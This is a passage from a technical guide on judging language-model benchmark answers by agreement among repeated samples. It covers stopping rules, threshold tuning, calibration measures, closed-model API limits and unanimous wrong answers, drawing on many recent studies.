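In *Certified Self-Consistency*, Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025) first calculate how many samples guarantee a chosen level of reliability if the evaluator fixes the number in advance. Let δ be the gap between the true shares of the two most common answers, k the number of options and ε the acceptable chance of error. Then n ≥ (2/δ²) × ln((k − 1)/ε) samples are enough for the top answer in the vote to be the model's true most common answer. With four options and a 5% chance of error, the formula gives 13 samples for a gap of 0.8, 33 for a gap of 0.5 and 205 for a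 gap of 0.2. It is cautious, so fewer may be enough, but it requires the gap, which the evaluator doesn't know beforehand.

Their stopping rule avoids this difficulty by keeping two running scores, which both start at 1. One compares the leading answer with the runner-up, and the other compares it with all the remaining answers together. Votes for the leader raise the scores, and votes for its rivals lower them. Sampling stops when both scores reach 1/ε. The evaluator can check the scores after every sample without raising the chance of error above ε. A single vote can at most double a score, so at ε = 0.05 the rule needs at least five samples, even if they all agree.

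This guarantee removes most of the savings from stopping early. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan tested the rule on MATH-500 with ε = 0.1. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it used an average of 9.7 samples out of a maximum of 10, 39.3 out of 50 and 74.9 out of 100. For the 1.5B version, the figures were 9.9, 45.6 and 86.5. Accuracy stayed within 0.4 points of the full vote. Allowing a much larger error, ε = 0.4, only reduced the 7B model's average from 74.9 samples to 73.1. The savings could be larger for a strong model on a four-option test, because its answers agree more often than these small models' free-form answers. With a maximum of ten samples, though, the rule has little room to stop early.

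If the samples run out first, the procedure returns the top answer but labels it "abstained". An evaluator could record such questions as skips. This rule would be a threshold with a clear statistical meaning, although with ten samples it might skip many questions.

The guarantee concerns the model's most common answer, which may be wrong. The abstract of *CITE*, a 2026 method that certifies one answer chosen in advance as the model's most common, also distinguishes the most common answer from the correct one. *CGES* aims more directly at correctness by combining the votes with token probabilities or scores from a separate model. It stops sampling when its estimated probability for one answer passes a threshold, so its results depend on how good those token probabilities or scores are.

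For a test with an agreement threshold, it is usually best to fix the number of samples and stop early only when the remaining samples can't change the result. Other stopping rules leave questions with different numbers of samples, and 3/3 agreement is much weaker evidence than 10/10. These rules also make it harder to try another threshold later.

### Tuning the threshold on held-out questions

The calculations show what a rule can filter out, but the best threshold for a particular model depends on how often its agreed answers are right. An evaluator can estimate this on held-out questions, which have known answers and don't count towards the final score. They draw as many samples per question as is practical, then work out the coverage and accuracy at every possible threshold. They can also draw random subsets of these samples to see whether five would have done as well as twenty. They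 then choose a rule and apply it once, unchanged, to the real test.

The evaluator should decide what the threshold is for before choosing it. Accuracy alone is a poor target because it tends to favour a threshold so strict that the model answers almost nothing. It is better to maximise coverage while keeping accuracy above a chosen level, or to maximise the total score under the test's penalty.

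A threshold is overfitted when it suits chance features of the held-out questions. Strict thresholds are especially prone to overfitting because they leave few answers from which to estimate accuracy. If 20 answers pass and 18 are right, the measured accuracy is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 68% to 99%. If one more of the 20 were wrong, the measured accuracy would fall to 85%.

Trying many settings makes this worse. Suppose ten combinations of temperature, sample size and threshold all have a true accuracy of 80%, and the evaluator measures each on 100 answers. Each measurement has a standard error of 4 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the ten will look about 86% accurate on average, or about 82% with 1,000 answers each. In practice the settings share many of the same answers, which makes the effect smaller but doesn't remove it. The accuracy to report is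 therefore the one on the final test.

An evaluator with ten samples has only five possible agreement thresholds above one half. Having so few options limits overfitting, unless the evaluator also chooses a separate threshold for every subject or model.

A finely adjustable rule can be very sensitive to its settings. In *ConSol*, lowering β from 0.949976 to 0.9498 would raise the required lead from 3 votes to 20. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity but describe no separate set of questions for choosing the settings. Overfitting is unlikely to explain savings as large as theirs, but it could account for small differences in accuracy.

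Held-out questions also need to resemble the real test. In the 9-of-10 study, Llama-3-8B's SURE answers at temperature 1.0 were right 94% of the time on MMLU-Redux but 41% of the time on MedQA. An evaluator who tuned the rule on general knowledge and used it on medicine would have greatly overestimated how often the SURE answers were right. With only a few dozen suitable questions, it is safer to choose a simple rule such as 8 of 10 in advance and use the questions to check that it isn't failing.

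### Right on every repeat

The strictest rule requires the model to answer correctly in every sample. This differs from a threshold of 100% agreement, which a model can meet by repeating the same mistake. Evaluators can use the rule to score reliability, but not to decide which answers to count on a new test, because applying it requires the answer key.

Google DeepMind launched a benchmark of this kind on November 24, 2026. Kelly (2026) announced it in *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* as a reliability test with 544 prompts. The prompts are easy for people. For example, one asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Many prompts include images, and the model writes a short answer instead of choosing a letter.

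The accompanying paper, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), defines pass@1 as ordinary accuracy on a single attempt. Pass@4 gives credit if at least one of four attempts is right, while pass^4 requires all four to be right. The prompts come in families of four closely related versions, and the main score, family pass^4, requires consistent success across both the versions and the repeated attempts.

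The researchers tested 18 models. The top five scored 96% to 98% on pass@1 but only 80.5% to 92.4% on family pass^4, averaging 85.8%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led. All five scored 100% when one success in a family's repeated attempts was enough, so they had the ability but didn't use it every time. Across all 18 models, the gap between this score and family pass^4 ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points.

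Some of the drop follows from arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time on every question and its mistakes are independent, it will get 89% of questions right four times out of four (0.97⁴) and 74% right ten times out of ten. If it instead always fails the same 3% of questions, both figures are 97%. A score of this kind therefore means little without the number of repeats, and comparing it with single-attempt accuracy helps to show whether the mistakes are scattered or concentrated. In this exam they were concentrated by type, with 73% of the wrong answers in visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than on text.

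The scores probably overstate how often models fail easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues built each family around an original prompt on which at least one of five models made a mistake in four attempts. This excluded the easy questions that all five models answered reliably.

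## Checking that agreement predicts correctness in open-weight and closed models

An agreement threshold helps only if answers with high agreement are right more often than answers with low agreement. Whether they are depends on the model, the questions, the prompt and the temperature, so the evaluator should check this on questions with known answers. The check uses only the stored votes and the answer key, so it works for both closed and open-weight models.

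### Does a share of 0.8 mean an 80% chance of being right?

Suppose an evaluator draws five samples for each of 200 labelled questions with four options, and every sample gives a valid answer. The evaluator groups the questions by the share of samples that gave the most common answer, then calculates how often that answer was correct in each group.

| Agreement share | Questions | Top answer right | Accuracy | Gap |
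|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100 | 88 | 88% | 12 points |
| 0.8 | 50 | 34 | 68% | 12 points |
| 0.6 | 30 | 15 | 50% | 10 points |
| 0.4 | 20 | 8 | 40% | 0 points |

In this invented example, a share of 0.8 means a 68% chance of being right. A reliability diagram, which plots accuracy against share, makes the gaps easy to see. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it show overconfidence.

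Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of questions in each group. Here it is (100 × 0.12 + 50 × 0.12 + 30 × 0.10 + 20 × 0)/200 = 0.105, so the share is off by 10.5 percentage points on average.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the share and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. At a share of 0.8, a right answer adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and a wrong one adds 0.8² = 0.64. Over all 200 questions, the score is 0.181. Lower is better, and giving every answer a confidence of 0.5 would always produce a score of 0.25.

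A confidence measure can have an ECE of 0 without helping to tell right answers from wrong ones. The model in the example got 145 of 200 questions right, so assigning every answer a confidence of 0.725 would give an ECE of 0. The Brier score for this constant confidence would be 0.199, slightly worse than the agreement share's. But the Brier score also depends on how many questions the model gets right, so a lower score for a stronger model does not prove better calibration.

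Both measures need many questions. With 34 correct answers out of 50, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from 53% to 80%. Even if the true accuracy were exactly 80%, the accuracy measured on a group of 50 questions would differ from it by about 4.5 points on average through chance alone.

Small samples also cause some overconfidence because they bias the top answer's share upwards. Larger samples would reduce this bias without changing the model itself.

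### Calibration and ranking

Ranking is how well the shares separate right answers from wrong ones. A common measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher share than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The AUROC in the example is 0.73, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

A threshold is useful only if right answers tend to have higher agreement shares than wrong ones. Squaring every share would change the calibration but not the order, so a threshold of 0.64 on the squares would select the same answers as 0.8 on the originals. If right and wrong answers have the same shares, no threshold can help, however good the calibration looks.

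Calibration matters when the evaluator sets the threshold from a probability. Suppose the penalty makes an answer worth counting only if it has at least a 70% chance of being right. An evaluator who treats the share as this chance would count answers with a share of 0.8, but those are right only 68% of the time. The labelled questions show that the threshold should be 1.0, but an evaluator without them has to rely on the share alone.

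### The evidence from older models

Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*, tested three ways to turn a set of samples into a confidence score. The first is the agreement share. The second, which they call FSD, is the top answer's share minus the runner-up's. The third uses entropy, a measure of how evenly the samples spread over the answers. If m different answers appear with shares p₁ to pₘ, the entropy-based score is 1 − (−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)/log m. The table applies all three to eight samples.

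| Split | Agreement | FSD | Entropy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5–1–1–1 | 0.625 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| 5–3 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 3–2–2–1 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.05 |

The entropy formula gives 0/0 for an 8–0 split, where the natural value is 1. Agreement is the same for 5–3 and 5–1–1–1, although the first has a serious rival answer. The entropy score is nearly the same for 5–3 and 3–2–2–1, because m counts only the answers that appeared. On a four-option test, always dividing by log 4 would give the 5–3 split a more sensible score of 0.52.

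Lyu and colleagues tested three closed and eight open-weight models on nine datasets. Four contain maths word problems (ASDiv, GSM8K, MultiArith and SVAMP) and three need several steps of reasoning (StrategyQA, Date Understanding and Sports Understanding). The other two cover planning for a robot (SayCan) and working out family relationships (CLUTRR). Most of the nine datasets have free-form answers instead of lettered options. The researchers drew 40 samples per question at temperature 0.4 and used five styles of prompt, one for the answer alone and four for some form of reasoning before the answer.

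The table gives average Brier scores. The last column is the best alternative they tried on each model.

| Model | Agreement | FSD | Entropy score | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (closed) | 0.151 | 0.159 | 0.175 | 0.179 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo (closed) | 0.221 | 0.207 | 0.205 | 0.271 |
| GPT-4 (closed) | 0.119 | 0.114 | 0.116 | 0.154 |
| LLaMA-7B | 0.232 | 0.235 | 0.241 | 0.474 |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.204 | 0.211 | 0.222 | 0.389 |
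| LLaMA-70B | 0.154 | 0.165 | 0.182 | 0.252 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.183 | 0.191 | 0.205 | 0.324 |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 0.216 | 0.215 | 0.220 | 0.384 |
| Olmo-7B | 0.202 | 0.223 | 0.240 | 0.514 |
| Olmo-7B, instruction-tuned | 0.239 | 0.246 | 0.250 | 0.478 |
| Olmo-7B, instruction-tuned with RLHF | 0.268 | 0.259 | 0.253 | 0.523 |

All three scores beat the alternatives on every model, but the alternative was much weaker for the open-weight models. It was the average probability of all output tokens, which probably depends as much on how predictable the wording is as on whether the answer is right. For GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, the alternative was the model's stated confidence.

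Training after the main phase made agreement less reliable. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, raised agreement's Brier score (lower is better) from 0.183 to 0.216 for Mistral and from 0.202 to 0.239 for Olmo. RLHF, which trains a model on human preferences between outputs, raised Olmo's score to 0.268, worse than the 0.25 from always predicting a 0.5 chance of being correct. Lyu and colleagues recommend FSD or entropy for models with RLHF and agreement for the rest, but they note that Olmo is the only model they compared directly with and without RLHF.

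Larger LLaMA models had better scores, and asking for reasoning first helped the larger models most. In a test of GPT-3.5-turbo on four datasets, taking more samples improved Brier scores on three of them. The gains mostly levelled off after 15 to 20 samples, but three to five samples were already much better than one.

They also tested thresholds directly, on GSM8K and CLUTRR with GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. They tuned a threshold on separate questions and used it to sort new answers into right and wrong. They measured sorting accuracy with macro-F1, which gives right and wrong answers equal weight. On GSM8K, the three scores had more than twice the macro-F1 of stated confidence.

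### Newer and harder tests

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports less encouraging results. The study uses 265,000 samples that 53 participants in a graduate computing course collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 per question at temperature 1.0. The table covers GPQA Diamond. In the last column, a rank correlation of 0 means that agreement does not predict correctness, and 1 is the maximum.

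| Model and prompt | Average share | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Accuracy at 0.8 or more | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano, direct | 0.76 | 40% | 0.36 | 0.37 | 50% | 0.21 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, direct | 0.82 | 52% | 0.30 | 0.32 | 64% | 0.35 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, step-by-step | 0.79 | 58% | 0.22 | 0.26 | 72% | 0.38 |
| GPT-4.1, direct | 0.89 | 48% | 0.41 | 0.42 | 52% | 0.20 |

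GPT-4.1 reached an agreement share of at least 0.8 on 77% of the results, but only 52% of those answers were right. All four Brier scores are worse than the 0.25 that a constant prediction of 0.5 would get, so the shares don't work as probabilities. They rank answers by correctness only weakly, though still better than chance. On AIME, where answers are whole numbers up to 999, the correlations were higher, from 0.31 for GPT-4.1 to 0.59 for one set of GPT-4.1 mini results.

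Ding suggests that RLHF and similar training may concentrate a model's probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right, but does not test this explanation. Because the participants wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions, Ding reran 48 questions with recorded versions and 20 samples each. GPT-4.1's samples again agreed with each other more than GPT-4.1 mini's did (0.89 against 0.82), and both models were right 48% of the time. The differences in ECE and rank correlation were in the same direction but too small to be conclusive with so few questions.

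A smaller check with Anthropic's Claude models used ten samples on each of 48 GPQA questions. Claude Opus 4.7 had an agreement share of at least 0.8 on 88% of the questions, and 64% of those answers were right. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, 80% of the answers with a share that high were right. Sonnet's ECE of 0.24 was lower than Opus's 0.35 but still large, and its rank correlation was higher (0.74 against 0.44). Overall accuracy was 63% for Sonnet and 58% for Opus, a difference of about two questions. These models reason internally, and Ding could not control the temperature.

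*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that accuracy rises with agreement across 36 model-dataset combinations. This supports using agreement in general, but a single curve for all 36 combinations can hide a model as overconfident as GPT-4.1.

### What access to the model changes

With an open-weight model, the evaluator can keep its exact files, choose any temperature and read the probability of every token. If the model answers with a single letter at temperature 1, the agreement share estimates that letter's probability, which the evaluator can instead read exactly in one pass. The evaluator still has to sample if the model reasons first, because the letter's probability then depends on the reasoning that came before it.

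Temperature also affects calibration. Near temperature 0, almost every share is close to 1, so ECE is roughly the model's error rate. Lyu and colleagues sampled at 0.4 and Ding at 1.0, which is one reason not to compare their figures directly.

Closed services now often fix these settings. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out temperature, top_p and top_k, the last two of which exclude unlikely tokens. The models adjust automatically when and how much they reason, and a request to switch reasoning off returns an error. According to AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*, the previous version on Amazon's cloud service accepts only 1.0 for temperature and only 0.99 for top_p, if either is set, and top_k is unavailable.

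OpenAI has similar restrictions. Users in *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on its developer forum, found that GPT-5 nano accepts only a temperature of 1. Another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models" (logprobs are the logarithms of token probabilities). GPT-5.1 still returned some logprobs. With GPT-5.4, developers could set the temperature or read token probabilities only if they turned reasoning off. OpenAI says reasoning can still be turned off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. If the GPT-5.4 rule still applies, developers cannot get token probabilities from the last two.

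An evaluator comparing an open-weight model with one of these should therefore sample the open-weight model at temperature 1 as well. Otherwise a difference in agreement may come from the different temperatures.

Closed models can also change or disappear. "gpt-5.6" is an alias that OpenAI routes to gpt-5.6-sol, so an evaluator who logs only the alias may not be able to tell later which model answered. OpenAI also announced that it would shut down gpt-5.2-chat-latest on August 10, 2026, after which nobody could repeat a test on it. Anthropic's guide describes an optional setting that sends requests blocked by Fable 5.2's safety filters to an older model. An evaluator who turns it on could mix votes from two models.

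Caching causes a problem only if it stores the reply. Anthropic's prompt caching reuses the processed question, so the model still generates a new answer each time. But software between the evaluator and the provider may store whole replies. If ten long explanations match word for word at temperature 1, they are probably one sample returned ten times.

It is safest to run the labelled questions and the real test in the same period, with the same settings and the most specific model name available. Repeating a few labelled questions at the end can reveal a change in the model's behaviour during the test.

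### Alternatives to agreement

Besides agreement, an evaluator can use the probability of the answer's tokens, the model's stated confidence, or P(True). For P(True), the evaluator shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and reads the probability of the token "True".

| Measure | Open-weight models | Closed reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement share | Available at any temperature | Available at the provider's settings |
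| Token probability | Available | Often unavailable |
| Stated confidence | Available | Available |
| P(True) | Available | Often only as a written "True" or "False" |

If a service doesn't provide probabilities, the evaluator could ask for the True-or-False judgement several times and use the proportion of "True" replies. That proportion is also an agreement share and has the same sampling error.

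*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) compares token probability with P(True) on five small open-weight models. It uses TruthfulQA, whose questions are designed to attract common misconceptions, and the harder part of ARC. Each model scored the text of every option by the average or sum of its tokens' log probabilities, rather than generating an answer. The table gives the AUROC for three of the models.

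| Test and model | Average token score | Summed token score | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC: Qwen2.5-7B | 0.555 | 0.753 | 0.886 |
| ARC: Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.693 | 0.759 |
| ARC: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.511 | 0.533 | 0.463 |
| TruthfulQA: Qwen2.5-7B | 0.593 | 0.742 | 0.667 |
| TruthfulQA: Phi-2 | 0.590 | 0.659 | 0.608 |
| TruthfulQA: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.614 | 0.578 | 0.494 |

P(True) was the best of the three for Qwen and Phi-2 on ARC, but the summed token score, which needs no second request, was better for both on TruthfulQA. For the DeepSeek model, P(True) ranked answers no better than chance on either test. In some cases P(True) improved the ranking but made ECE or the Brier score worse. It could still help an evaluator in those cases if they set the threshold from labelled questions.

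The evidence on stated confidence conflicts. Lyu and colleagues found it clearly worse than agreement. *Position* (2026), a paper on training models to be consistent, cites research showing that models often overstate their confidence and that reinforcement learning can make this worse. On 50 GPQA questions with GPT-4.1 mini, Ding found rank correlations of 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True), but the uncertainty was too large to tell which measure was best. The model gave a readable confidence rating on only 39 of the 50 questions.

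*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite on 100 short-answer trivia questions. For models from two families, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.956 and 0.937, against 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement with three further samples. But the two models made only nine and eight mistakes, so a few different answers could change these figures considerably. Using only three samples also produces many ties in the agreement scores. When the researchers reworded the request for confidence without changing its meaning, between 4% and 9% of answers crossed a confidence threshold of 0.8.

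For a closed model, agreement and stated confidence are the practical choices. Asking for stated confidence takes only a few extra tokens, so an evaluator can collect both and check which is better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones on the labelled questions. The request changes the prompt, so the evaluator should include it in both the labelled questions and the real test.

### Recalibrating the share on labelled questions

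Recalibration replaces each share with a better estimate of the chance of being right. The simplest estimate is each group's accuracy. In the worked example, 0.8 becomes 0.68 and 1.0 becomes 0.88, which brings ECE on those 200 questions to zero. The evaluator needs other questions to test whether the correction works.

Isotonic regression is a more careful version that fits steps that never fall as the share rises. If answers at 0.7 happened to be right more often than those at 0.8, it would give both groups the same combined estimate. Temperature scaling adjusts the model's option scores with a single number, which Phalod fitted on a held-out fifth of each dataset. It cannot be used when the service hides those scores. This number is separate from the sampling temperature.

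None of these methods fixes a poor ranking. Temperature scaling changes how extreme the probabilities are, and isotonic regression can merge groups but cannot reverse their order.

The correction may also fail on a new dataset. In the 9-of-10 study, Llama-3-8B's consistent answers were far more accurate on MMLU-Redux than on MedQA, so a correction learned on MMLU-Redux would have greatly overstated their accuracy on MedQA.

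Phalod's results suggest that P(True) would have the same problem, although the study did not transfer a correction from one test to the other. If Qwen2.5-7B answered only the questions with the highest P(True) and kept errors to 10%, it could answer 46.3% of ARC but only 0.3% of TruthfulQA.

Changing the prompt alone can make the correction inaccurate. In Ding's paired comparison of prompts for GPT-4.1 mini, answers with a share of at least 0.8 were right 61% of the time when the model answered directly and 72% when it reasoned step by step. The evaluator should therefore recalibrate for each combination of model, prompt, temperature and subject.

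*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* describes a method that needs no answer key. The method checks whether further samples agree with an answer, pools these checks over many questions, and uses isotonic regression to predict agreement from another confidence score. This can save a lot of sampling, but the result is an estimate of agreement, so it will be too high wherever agreement overstates correctness.

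### Closed and open-weight models on mmJEE-Eval

Mukherjee and Ghosh (2025) report in *mmJEE-Eval* that closed models score far higher than open-weight ones on an exam with negative marking. The benchmark contains 1,460 questions from JEE Advanced, the entrance exam for India's leading technical institutes. Each question is presented as an image, in English or Hindi. The researchers ran each model ten times and also calculated its marks out of 360 on the 2025 exam, with and without an agreement threshold.

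A wrong answer loses 1 mark on single-answer questions, which are worth 3, and on matching questions, which are worth 4. Choosing any wrong option loses 2 marks on questions with several correct options. Numerical questions have no penalty.

| Model | Accuracy, 2025 questions | Marks | Marks with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 9.3% | −46 | −7 |
| InternVL3 8B (open-weight) | 12.5% | −22 | 13 |
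| Grok 4 Fast (closed) | 17.6% | 27 | 40 |
| InternVL3 78B (open-weight) | 23.6% | 30 | 44 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (open-weight) | 43.8% | 118 | 129 |
| Qwen3 VL 235B (open-weight) | 46.2% | 130 | 134 |
| OpenAI o3 (closed) | 72.7% | 240 | 241 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (closed) | 77.4% | 254 | 285 |
| GPT-5 (closed) | 79.5% | 291 | 295 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (closed) | 79.8% | 300 | 300 |

The best closed model leads the best open-weight model by 34 points in accuracy and by 170 marks, or 47% of the total. The threshold reduces the lead by only 4 marks. These are 2025 models, and one closed model, Grok 4 Fast, scored below several open-weight models.

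Mukherjee and Ghosh say open-source models have "poor calibration" because InternVL3 78B's score moved erratically as they changed the threshold, while GPT-5's was more stable. But a score can be stable because the model gets most questions right and usually repeats its answer. Marks depend on accuracy as well as calibration. Suppose one model gives the same letter in every run of a question and is right on 80 of 100 single-answer questions. Without skipping, it scores 80 × 3 − 20 = 220 marks, with an ECE of 0.20. Another model's most common answer always has a share of 0.4 and is right on 40 questions. That model scores only 40 × 3 − 60 = 60 marks, but its ECE is 0.

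The marks gained from using a threshold are no better as a measure of calibration. Random choice gained 39 marks, more than any model, because skipping blind guesses avoids penalties. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 31, while the slightly more accurate Gemini 2.5 Flash gained none.

The thresholds on single-answer questions were also very low, at 35% for GPT-5 and 30% for InternVL3 78B. With ten valid answers and four options, some letter must appear at least three times, so a model with a 30% threshold never skips a question. A 35% threshold requires at least four matching answers, which a blind guesser would produce 79% of the time. To find out which models are better calibrated, an evaluator would have to compare agreement with accuracy on each question, using the same samples.

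## When the samples agree on a wrong answer

If a model gives the same wrong letter in every sample, the answer passes any agreement threshold and loses marks under negative marking.

### Why more samples don't help

Agreement among repeated samples is weaker evidence than agreement among separate witnesses, because the samples come from the same parameters and prompt and so share any misconceptions the model has. Even if the draws are independent, more of them only give a better estimate of which answer the model is most likely to give.

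Suppose a model picks one wrong option 60% of the time and the right option 40% of the time. The table shows how often the wrong option wins the vote and how often it reaches an 80% agreement threshold. The last column is for a model that picks the wrong option 95% of the time.

| Samples | Wrong option wins (60%) | Wrong option reaches threshold (60%) | Wrong option reaches threshold (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
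| 5 | 68% | 34% | 98% |
| 15 | 79% | 9% | 99% |
| 45 | 91% | 0.4% | over 99.9% |

More samples make the first model's wrong answer more likely to win, but also make a strict threshold more likely to reject it. For the second model, the threshold is almost useless at any number of samples.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how often wrong samples match. If n samples are wrong and nₐ of them give the wrong answer a, the chance that two wrong samples picked at random match is the sum of nₐ(nₐ − 1)/(n(n − 1)) over all wrong answers. For five wrong samples of B and one of C, this is (5 × 4)/(6 × 5) = 0.67. If a model spread its mistakes evenly over the three wrong options of a four-option question, this chance would average one third.

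The study used two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, because their reasoning can be switched off without changing the parameters. On GPQA Diamond, two wrong samples from the smaller model gave the same answer 77% of the time with reasoning and 65% without. For the larger model, the figures were 74% and 61%. Reasoning raised the rate of matching wrong answers in all ten comparisons across five benchmarks.

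Reasoning also made mistakes rarer. The share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. The two effects roughly cancelled out. On MATH-500, going from one sample to eight removed about a quarter of the errors for both reasoning and non-reasoning models.

### Strong models on the law school test

Ku's study of the US law school admission test shows that an agreement threshold can do little to help a strong model. Besides the 1,037 older questions, Ku used an official 77-question test released after the models' training data ended. Five of the eight models (GPT-5, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking) gave the same letter in all five samples on 95% to 97% of these 77 questions. The two small models did so on 22% and 38%.

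Ku writes that the larger models repeated their few errors identically in all five samples, but that can be true only of the errors left after voting. On the official test, the first samples of those five models contained 12 errors in total, and voting corrected three. On the older questions, GPT-5's first samples contained about 28 errors, and voting corrected 18.

GPT-5's samples disagreed on about 75 of the older questions, and its top answer was wrong on about 10 questions in the whole set. A threshold of 5 of 5 would therefore skip about 75 questions, and its top answer would have been right on at least about 65 of them. If most of the remaining errors are unanimous, as Ku reports, the threshold would remove very few wrong answers.

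A strict threshold is therefore a poor choice for such a model unless wrong answers are penalised very heavily. The evaluator should also check how often unanimous answers are right on the labelled questions, since that is usually the highest accuracy any threshold can reach.

### Unanimous answers to medical questions

Unanimous mistakes are much more common with weaker models or harder questions. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) drew eight answers per question from Qwen3-8B on four medical tests.

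| Test | Questions with a unanimous answer | Unanimous answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 59% | 13.4% |
| MMLU-Pro, medical questions | 59% | 17.7% |
| MedMCQA | 55% | 22.3% |
| MedXpertQA | 29% | 79.0% |

On MedQA, 100 of Qwen3-8B's 746 unanimous answers (13.4%) were wrong, at least according to the published key. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a medical reasoning model of the same size, got only 6.2% of its unanimous answers wrong on that test. On MedXpertQA, an expert-level test, Qwen3-8B did little better than guessing.

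Wang and colleagues built a filter called ProbeGuard that looks for weak support behind a unanimous answer. They call a skip "abstention".

ProbeGuard takes the conclusion from each of the eight explanations. A separate language model estimates how strongly each conclusion implies the others, on the theory that explanations based on real knowledge should support one another. The tested model then writes search queries for evidence against its own answer, and the system uses them to retrieve medical documents. The model answers eight more times with these documents in the prompt. ProbeGuard combines the support between the explanations with the share of new answers that match the original, and it counts the answer only if the total is above a cutoff.

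On the first three tests in the table, the opposing documents overturned 14.0% to 26.5% of the wrong unanimous answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones. On MedQA, telling the model to argue the other side without documents overturned none of the 746 answers. The documents therefore help expose mistakes, but they left most of the wrong answers unchanged.

ProbeGuard sets its cutoff on labelled questions. For each possible cutoff, it calculates the probability of seeing so few mistakes if the true error rate were at the limit the evaluator has chosen. For example, if 40 answers pass, 2 are wrong and the limit is 15%, that probability is 4.9%. Because ProbeGuard tries several cutoffs, it requires a smaller probability for each one. It keeps the cutoff that meets this requirement and lets the most answers through.

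The result is a guarantee, at a chosen confidence level, that the error rate among the answered questions will not exceed the limit. The guarantee does not apply to any single answer, and it assumes that later questions come from the same distribution as the labelled ones.

With an error limit of 15% on MedQA, ProbeGuard answered 55% of the unanimous questions, and 9.0% of those answers were wrong. The improvement is modest, because only 13.4% of all unanimous answers were wrong, which was already within the limit. At these rates, ProbeGuard would skip about 333 of all 746 questions, including about 63 with wrong answers and 270 with right ones. The check also took a median of 114 seconds per question, compared with 72 seconds to generate the answers.

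### Agreement before the reasoning is finished

Some methods save compute by looking for agreement within a single piece of reasoning. They interrupt the model at regular intervals, ask for its current answer, and end the reasoning once several answers in a row match. In *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026) tested this approach with two small reasoning models on three sets of maths problems.

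Successive answers agreed at some point in 679 of 684 pieces of reasoning, half the time within the first tenth of the text. The answer at that point was right only 27.5% of the time, compared with 85.2% when the models finished the same reasoning.

These figures don't measure how reliable agreement between finished samples is, because the interrupted answers all come from one line of reasoning. Each depends on most of the same text as the one before. In self-consistency, each sample is a separate, complete line of reasoning, so a mistake in one may not appear in the others.

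The model may not have settled on an answer when the evaluator asks for one partway through its reasoning. Mo and colleagues asked for the answer at the same points with two different wordings. The two replies differed 54% of the time in the first tenth of the reasoning and 16% of the time by the final third. An evaluator should therefore let each sample finish and count it as one vote, however many times its answer appears along the way.

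### Weighting votes by confidence

If wrong samples outnumber right ones, the evaluator could give more weight to samples in which the model is more confident. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, call this method CISC. It collects a confidence score for each sample, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and picks the answer with the highest total weight. If three samples give B with a weight of 0.15 each and two give C with 0.275 each, C wins by 0.55 to 0.45.

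They tested nine open-weight models on four sets of reasoning questions. With P(True), the best confidence score, ten weighted samples matched the accuracy of about 19 unweighted ones. When both methods used ten samples, weighting raised accuracy by a relative 1.1%, which would take a score of 70.0% to 70.8%.

The weights help only if confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong answers to the same question. Good calibration across questions does not ensure this. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time on easy questions and 5% of the time on hard ones, and it gives every easy answer a confidence of 0.95 and every hard answer 0.05. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but all the votes on any one question have equal weight. In the CISC tests, a simple yes-or-no confidence rating had the lowest calibration error but improved the vote least. Given a right and a wrong answer to the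 same question, P(True) was higher for the right one 62.3% of the time.

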